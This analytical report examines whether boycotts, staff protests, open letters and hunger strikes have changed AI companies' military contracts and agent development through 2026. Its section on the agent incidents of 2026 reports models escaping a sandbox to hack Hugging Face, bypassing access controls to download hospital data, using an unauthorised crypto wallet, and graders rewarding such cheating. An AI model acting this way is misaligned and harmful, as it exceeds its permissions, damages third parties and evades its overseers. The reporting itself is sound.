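OpenAI announced new contract language on March 2, three days after its first announcement. The boycott could hardly have affected revenue by then. The speed of the change suggests the company was reacting to bad publicity, its employees and fear of what might follow. This fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly through news coverage. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also attributes the change to the backlash, though nobody had formally signed the new language at the time.

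| Subject | First version | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on deliberate tracking and monitoring |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded in the published text | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
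| Autonomous weapons | Banned only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on purchased data is probably the most important addition. US authorities can legally buy location records and other personal information from data brokers, so a contract that allowed every lawful use might have let them use AI to analyse this data. According to The Atlantic, Anthropic had sought similar protection, and the disagreement helped end its talks with the Pentagon. OpenAI obtained at least some of the wording Anthropic had wanted, after the public reaction made OpenAI's deal harder to defend.

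Lawyers disagree about how much the new wording would achieve. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement with regard to surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, agreed that it was better but thought the word "intentionally" left the government a lot of discretion. Intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and they do not treat this as intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, and the unpublished clauses could strengthen or weaken the published ones.

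On weapons, OpenAI relies more on technology than on the contract. It argues that a weapon able to choose its own targets would need a model running on the weapon, while the agreement covers only models in the cloud. This argument is sensible for a drone that loses its connection, but it applies less well to software that selects targets at a headquarters and sends them to people or machines elsewhere.

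The amendment therefore placed substantive limits on surveillance uses but none on weapons uses. It did not reduce OpenAI's military business. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that on August 31 the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work. A week later, Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described documents in which the military asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the signed contract did not contain the phrase, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

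### How the government punished a refusal

Anthropic faced pressure from the opposite direction. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, including by contractors. The government used its legal powers, so this was not reputational pressure as defined here, but the label could also damage Anthropic's reputation with companies that the order did not cover.

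Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by early March. The threat to its other business was more serious, since many large companies sell to the military and might have stopped using Claude to be safe.

Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's wider measures were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The measures included orders for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop doing even unrelated business with it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

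On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is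 Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The risk of government retaliation raises the expected cost of conceding to a protest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a military contract would earn a company $20 million and a protest threatens to cost it $60 million. The company should drop the contract. If dropping it also brings a one in four chance of a $400 million government penalty, the expected cost of conceding rises from $20 million to $120 million, and the company should keep the contract. Activists would then need to threaten at least $120 million in damage, twice as much as before, even if the government never imposes the penalty.

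Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that its leaders valued the two prohibitions for their own sake or expected refusal to help them with customers and staff. No large campaign had forced the company to refuse, so its decision is better evidence that founders with strong convictions can act differently from what the models predict than that protest works.

### Google's employees protest again

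In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military and kept the contract.

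The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock interpreted the agreement as also requiring Google to adjust its safety filters if they prevent a lawful use. He considered the agreement weaker on surveillance than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had attracted far more criticism.

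The 2026 protest was much smaller relative to the company's size. In 2018 about 4,000 of Alphabet's 85,000 employees, or nearly 5%, signed the Maven letter. In 2026, 1,000 of about 190,000 employees, or roughly 0.5%, signed. Some of the difference may be due to lack of awareness. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter.

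Google's response to the 2018 Maven protest also made later protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, a former engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company responded by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened employees' position.

The choices of Google's competitors also mattered. In 2018 Google could leave military AI to others and still lead the field in research. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the government was punishing Anthropic, the one developer that refused. A Google employee who objected could move to Anthropic but had few other clear alternatives among leading developers.

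### How much leverage employees have

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the success of AI workers' protests to a shared culture and a shortage of talent. It also notes signs that resistance to military work has weakened.

Surveys show that researchers' objections depend heavily on the project. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They found that 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer strongly opposed work on military logistics software. The academics who threatened to boycott a South Korean university over autonomous weapons in 2018 therefore held a common view.

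In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 38% of 160 AI professionals at US companies felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, 24% felt negative, and the rest were neutral. The sample was small, and people who agree to answer questions about military work may not be typical. The survey also predates ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the growth of the leading AI companies, so it is weak evidence about current opinion.

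A general-purpose contract makes these differences of opinion harder to use. Maven had a specific purpose that many employees objected to. An agreement for "any lawful purpose" covers logistics and office work as well as targeting, and the people who build the model may never learn which uses the military chooses.

Employees can also demand higher pay for work they disapprove of. In a 1996 study, the economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University to choose between similar jobs at different organisations. Nearly nine in ten preferred writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society to writing them for Camel cigarettes, and the median student wanted another $15,000 a year to switch to Camel. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may be less principled when they have a real offer.

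Data on actual pay point in the same direction. Using Swedish records, Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu found that workers in industries with better environmental reputations earned about 9% less than workers in industries with worse ones, and that the gap was larger for highly skilled workers. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found a wage premium for work that people consider immoral. In their laboratory experiments, the participants who cared least about acting morally were the most willing to do such work.

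That last result limits what employees can achieve. A company can fill the jobs with people who object less, so it doesn't have to pay enough to persuade its strongest critics. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 specialists at an average cost of $1 million a year. If a military contract forces it to pay all of them 9% more, the added cost is $180 million a year. If only 100 object and it can replace them by offering 9% more for those jobs, the added cost is $9 million a year, plus the expense of recruitment and delay. These figures are invented, and the Swedish estimate may not apply to AI researchers, who often have offers from several companies.

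None of the wage studies examined AI companies, and most compare whole industries or types of work. They cannot show what happens when a company that employees admired takes on one contested contract. The wage premium would also not measure the damage from losing a few people who are hard to replace. In 2018 Google had reason to fear such losses over a $15 million contract. By 2026 the damage from a similar number of resignations would have had to outweigh both access to a much larger defence market and the risk of being treated like Anthropic.

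## Campaigns against building advanced AI and autonomous agents

Protesters against military contracts asked companies to turn away a customer, while other campaigners have asked developers to delay certain systems or not build them. These other campaigns have not stopped any frontier developer from training a model or selling an agent. In 2026, developers changed how they test and monitor their models because of a series of incidents with misbehaving agents. Three years of campaigning had not visibly led to such changes.

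### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to begin a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the demand did not cover other AI research or products already on the market.

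More than 1,100 people signed the letter within days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. Fortune (2023) reported on March 29 that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. In April, Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI therefore did part of what the letter asked, but Altman did not present this as a concession.

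No leading laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, whose largest version probably used more computing power than GPT-4. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed.

The March 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A laboratory that paused alone would have given its rivals a six-month advantage, and the signatories had little they could withhold from one that continued. A second statement, published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed this statement, which did not ask them to do anything.

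### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000 and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

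Companies did not change their plans. Meta kept the name Superintelligence Labs, and two weeks later Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team, which it said would keep the technology under human control.

Companies could ignore the call to ban superintelligence more easily than the 2023 call for a pause. The pause letter set a threshold that a laboratory could cross within months and a date by which anyone could check compliance. No company had yet built superintelligence, so every product on sale complied with the proposed ban. The statement calling for the ban also did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed or the public approved. These features helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about most other issues, but they also meant that it put little pressure on any particular company.

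### The case against fully autonomous agents

A more specific proposal came from four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, classify systems by how much of a program the model controls:

| Type of system | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
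| Router | Which path the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | It writes new code and runs it |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give up more control. Language models produce errors that look correct. Such an error may lead a model that chooses tools to pick the wrong one, and a multi-step agent may base further steps on the error. Nothing limits what a fully autonomous agent may do with it. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, because the user has less to do. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

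The paper's evidence consists of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. It includes no measurements of how often agents of each type cause harm, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is based on reasoning about how the systems work.

The proposal is also unclear about which products it would rule out. Its table classifies any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its text limits the term to systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to one folder on a computer would be acceptable. Under the text's definition, a company could comply with the proposal by adding restrictions, but under the table's it would have to give up one of its fastest-growing products.

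No large developer is known to have changed its plans because of the paper. Anthropic introduced Claude Code the same month, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. Hugging Face itself distributes smolagents, a free library for building agents that write their actions as code, although the library offers ways to isolate that code from the rest of the computer.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

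PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general models until developers can show that they are safe. It relies on lobbying and lawful demonstrations. In June 2025 several dozen supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over a narrower issue, accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint that August. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

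Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that lasted about a month. He called on the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Anthropic made no public concession, and on September 29 it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it promoted for building agents.

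Michael Trazzi and then Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet after about two weeks. Hassabis did not make the promise.

The following January, however, Hassabis said in an interview at Davos that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. This is close to what the London strikers had wanted him to say. He had expressed support for international coordination before the strike, so the strike may not have influenced him. The statement also did not require Google to change anything, since the condition was nowhere near being met. It counts as a public statement, the lowest level on the scale of outcomes.

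By July 2026 many people inside the companies were asking for something similar. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

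The signatories included executives, so this was not a staff revolt like the one over Project Maven. The employees did not ask their own companies to stop anything. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is also why the 2023 letter failed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

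### The KAIST boycott

A boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over what its researchers might build got a response almost at once. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a large arms manufacturer. On April 4 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

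KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied within hours that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and would do no research that violated human dignity. Walsh and his colleagues called off the boycott within a week.

KAIST was a good target for a boycott because a university depends on the goodwill of other researchers, and almost everyone whose opinion mattered to KAIST worked in the same field as the signatories. Conceding was also easy for KAIST, because it denied that it had planned such weapons.

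The president's assurance is hard to evaluate because he did not define meaningful human control or invite anyone to inspect the work. The centre stayed open, and its announced projects included command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software for recognising and tracking objects, all of which could become parts of an autonomous weapon. Hanwha also remained free to develop weapons elsewhere. The boycott gave critics a public standard to hold KAIST to. KAIST never said which projects, if any, it dropped, so whether the boycott ended any research is unknown.

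### What polls can add

Campaigners often argue that the public supports them. The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll it had commissioned alongside its 2025 statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

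The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll as showing that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll supports a weaker claim, because that 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would accept fast development under some rules.

Polls by other organisations also find a cautious public, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that 51% of US adults would support the six-month pause and 25% would oppose it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

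These questions are about AI in general or a system that does not yet exist, so they are weak evidence of what people think about agents. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed may still be happy to have an agent book a flight. Pew found that opinion varies greatly with the task. About three quarters of Americans were willing to let AI help forecast the weather, but a similar share wanted it to play no role in advising people about their religious faith.

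People can also answer a poll without giving anything up. The consumers in the boycott studies often kept buying from companies they disapproved of, and most ChatGPT users stayed during QuitGPT. Majorities this large are more likely to matter to politicians, who need votes, than to a company whose customers keep paying.

### Experiments on protest tactics

Small groups have to choose between polite tactics and tactics that get attention. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied this choice in six experiments, reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). They showed people accounts of protests by animal rights, anti-abortion, anti-Trump and other activists. Some participants learned of moderate tactics and others of extreme ones, meaning actions that people consider harmful to others or highly disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

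In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of them, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. The effect hardly depended on participants' politics or their existing views on the issue. They judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the activists and stopped identifying with them.

However, one group's radical tactics may benefit a more moderate group in the same movement. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

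The two results are compatible because a group that blocks roads can lose supporters while increasing support for a calmer organisation. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found signs of this outside the laboratory when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. In surveys before and after the protests, support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The surveys had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that month may have contributed.

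On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI if the public can tell the two apart, which may be difficult because their names and aims are so similar. The findings don't cover the hunger strikes, because a person fasting on a pavement harms nobody else and disrupts very little. All these studies measure what the public thinks of activists, and none shows that a company changed its plans. In the nuclear power study, disruptive tactics were followed by fewer cancellations, after accounting for the variety of tactics.

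Threats of violence are different from reputational pressure. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning of a threat by a man who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said it had already cut ties with him and was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

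Nobody has measured how these events affected support for either group. Feinberg and colleagues' results suggest they reduced it, since people react badly to tactics they consider immoral. The events also force campaigners to spend time distancing themselves from violence, and may make employees who share some of their worries less willing to speak to them. The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support by comparison with radicals, but nobody there suspected the moderates of being connected to an attack.

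### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the models escaped, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days. Hugging Face employed the researchers who had argued against fully autonomous agents 17 months earlier.

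The attack caused the kind of concrete, traceable harm that Pi and colleagues had found missing in the dispute over the 2023 pause letter. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, so a campaign that had persuaded OpenAI to stop selling agents might not have prevented it.

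The industry first responded within days, when many companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which were about three to six months behind the models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI and Google added their names after the letter's publication, and Anthropic did not sign. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia also formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

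OpenAI set up a public page about the attack but did not immediately reveal everything it knew. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI had begun to disclose incidents before the Reuters story, since the page already existed, but the story probably made it disclose more, or sooner.

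By October 16 the page described 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

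Training was part of the problem. Developers use automated graders to score a model's work, and training makes behaviour that earns higher scores more likely. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently penalise the break-in. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that similar errors rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face.

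The incident with the greatest political effect was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the company did not reveal this until September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reported Anthony Albanese's reaction. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that laws due from 2027 might oblige AI companies to report such breaches, and that the affair had also increased scrutiny of new data centres. By November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed that officials in Canberra had been slow too.

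OpenAI says it has responded with stronger security controls and better grading. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It now monitors all training and evaluation activity for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted.

These are changes to internal policy, the second level on the scale of outcomes, and they go further than anything the open letters or hunger strikes obtained. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to make them. A model that cheats on its tests is a worse product, and a company that attacks others by accident risks lawsuits and regulation. The companies named in *Gender Shades* similarly had their own reasons when they made their facial recognition more accurate.

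The incidents did not make agents shameful to sell or use. Codex was still gaining users the month after the attack on Hugging Face. The closest thing to a withdrawal was the model release that OpenAI cancelled in September. The earlier incidents may have made the company more cautious about that model's test results, but it kept selling its other agents.

### Anthropic's delay

The attack on Hugging Face also influenced a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because the attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal by attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

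On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company needed time to better align the model and secure its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

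As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside forecasters expect it to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimates below are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

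| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

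The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and it can keep using its existing models to develop methods for the next one. By this estimate, it gains about one day for every two or three weeks that it postpones pretraining. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply to each new model. Lifland thinks his figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. His estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the company keeps the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress.

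All five estimates use models from the same group, the AI Futures Project, so the two sources are not independent. The estimates also measure only time. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if it hardly changed the date of the next breakthrough.

The available evidence doesn't show that reputational pressure caused this delay. No campaign had asked for a six-week postponement, and the hunger striker who asked Anthropic to stop had gone home more than a year earlier. Amodei wrote in September that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He attributed the delay to the speed of progress and to another company's accident. A chief executive has reasons not to mention public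 criticism, but nothing in the timing suggests that it was decisive.

A good reputation may still have made the decision easier. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that applicants may name a practice because they want to fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Investors, at least, did not punish the company, whose shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, though one morning's price is weak evidence of why people were buying.

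## What the evidence implies for pressure against autonomous agents

Companies in the earlier cases gave up contested work more readily under some conditions. The table gives each condition, a supporting case, and a judgment of how far autonomous agents met it in December 2026. No study has tested the conditions together, and most of the cases come from other industries.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Do agents meet it? |
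|---|---|---|
| The target has other business | Utilities with few reactors cancelled more of them | Google does, OpenAI partly, Anthropic hardly |
| The demand is specific and has a substitute | McDonald's replaced foam cups with paper | Only for limits on features or uses |
| People can trace a visible harm to one company | The eating disorder chatbot Tessa closed within days | Sometimes, since the incidents of 2026 |
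| Few rivals can take over | Cancelled reactors had no new owner | No |
| Employees, customers or investors care and can act | Employees got Google out of Project Maven | Employees and large customers might; ordinary shareholders can't |
| Officials help | A UN convention backed the pledge against sterile seeds | US officials have both helped and hindered |
| Outsiders can check the promise | Researchers retested the software criticised in *Gender Shades* | Only for products on sale |

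### How much developers depend on agents

Anthropic has the least to fall back on. Its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $10 billion a year at the end of April and more than $14 billion in June. Claude Code's share of revenue in May was therefore between about 21% and 30%. By August an outside tracker estimated Claude Code's annualised revenue at $15 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualised, which implies a share of a little over a fifth.

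Agents as a whole bring in more than that. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its developer platform as an "agentic development environment", so part of the platform's income comes from agents that customers build. Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat assistant. A campaign that asks the company to keep the chatbot and drop the agent will soon be asking it to split a single product. Anthropic also has no unrelated business such as advertising, since all its revenue comes from metered use of its models and from subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

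OpenAI has more consumer business, but less than it used to. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts total revenue for that quarter at about $10 billion. OpenAI has not published the share of revenue that comes from agents.

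OpenAI employees' use of the company's own agent, Codex, may show where business customers are heading. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work use among employees. Outside OpenAI, adoption was lower and less even, but the number of active users still grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people who were not software developers.

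Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it could lose an agent product with little effect on its profits. That makes it the best target under the rule for when companies concede. But the diversified companies that gave up reactors and genetic engineering often had managers who saw that work as peripheral, and Google's managers are unlikely to see AI that way.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying for much of its computing power if it withdrew a product. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes one equipment lease that will cost about $125 billion over five years. Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it does not use. It could use the idle chips for other work, most obviously training models and running agents for its own research.

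### Who could replace a withdrawn agent

Three American developers supply the models inside most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined. They compete for the same customers, so the market may be harder to influence than this concentration suggests. The number of people using OpenAI's agents doubled between July and August. Amplifying (2026), an outside site that ranks 47 coding agents, found that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Code that month, many of its users could have moved to Codex at once.

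Large businesses would take longer to switch. PitchBook's second-quarter analyst note, *Anthropic* (2026), credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding. Its customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software, and into their compliance rules. They would have to redo some of that work to change suppliers. Rivals might also lack the computing power to serve everyone who left, since Anthropic itself has sometimes sought more capacity than cloud providers would supply.

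Open-weight models limit what a campaign could achieve even if it persuaded all three American suppliers. In July they were about three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. PitchBook's analysts argue that open-weight models don't replace the integration and support that large customers pay for. This is a reason to expect those customers to switch to open-weight models more slowly, but a company with good engineers could build much of the integration itself.

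### Tracing the harm to a company

After the incidents of 2026, critics can point to specific agents, dates and victims. Anthropic has had such incidents too. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

In most of these cases the developer was running the agent itself, so nobody else could be blamed. Responsibility is less clear when a customer runs the agent. The developer could blame the customer, as the hiring software company Workday blamed employers. Franzen reports that Anthropic says it is uncertain when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deployed it. The harms easiest to trace have therefore come largely from tests and internal research, while most campaigns would target products on sale.

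### Customers, employees and shareholders

Anthropic depends on businesses far more than on individuals. In the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. Nolan reports that the company's top five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If those five were equal in size, each would bring in more than $3 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. That is nearly 30 times what OpenAI would lose in Alberto's scenario, in which 10 million people leave ChatGPT.

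These customers could also leave quickly, because usage-based sales make up 80% of Anthropic's revenue and much of it comes without a long-term commitment. They also have reputations of their own, so campaigners could put pressure on them directly. A few such customers might have the kind of influence that banks had over coal companies. But these customers want agents because the agents do useful work. A bank that stopped lending to a coal company could lend to somebody else, but a software company that gave up coding agents would have to hire more programmers or work more slowly than its competitors.

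Cloud companies are another possible point of pressure. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But all three earn money from these sales, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. All three also sell competing agents, so they would have trouble justifying a refusal to sell Claude's.

Employees still have influence, and Anthropic warns investors that it could lose staff who believe it is not living up to its values. In the first half of 2026, its stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion, an average of more than $400,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. People with that much stock lose money if a protest damages the company, but they can also afford to resign.

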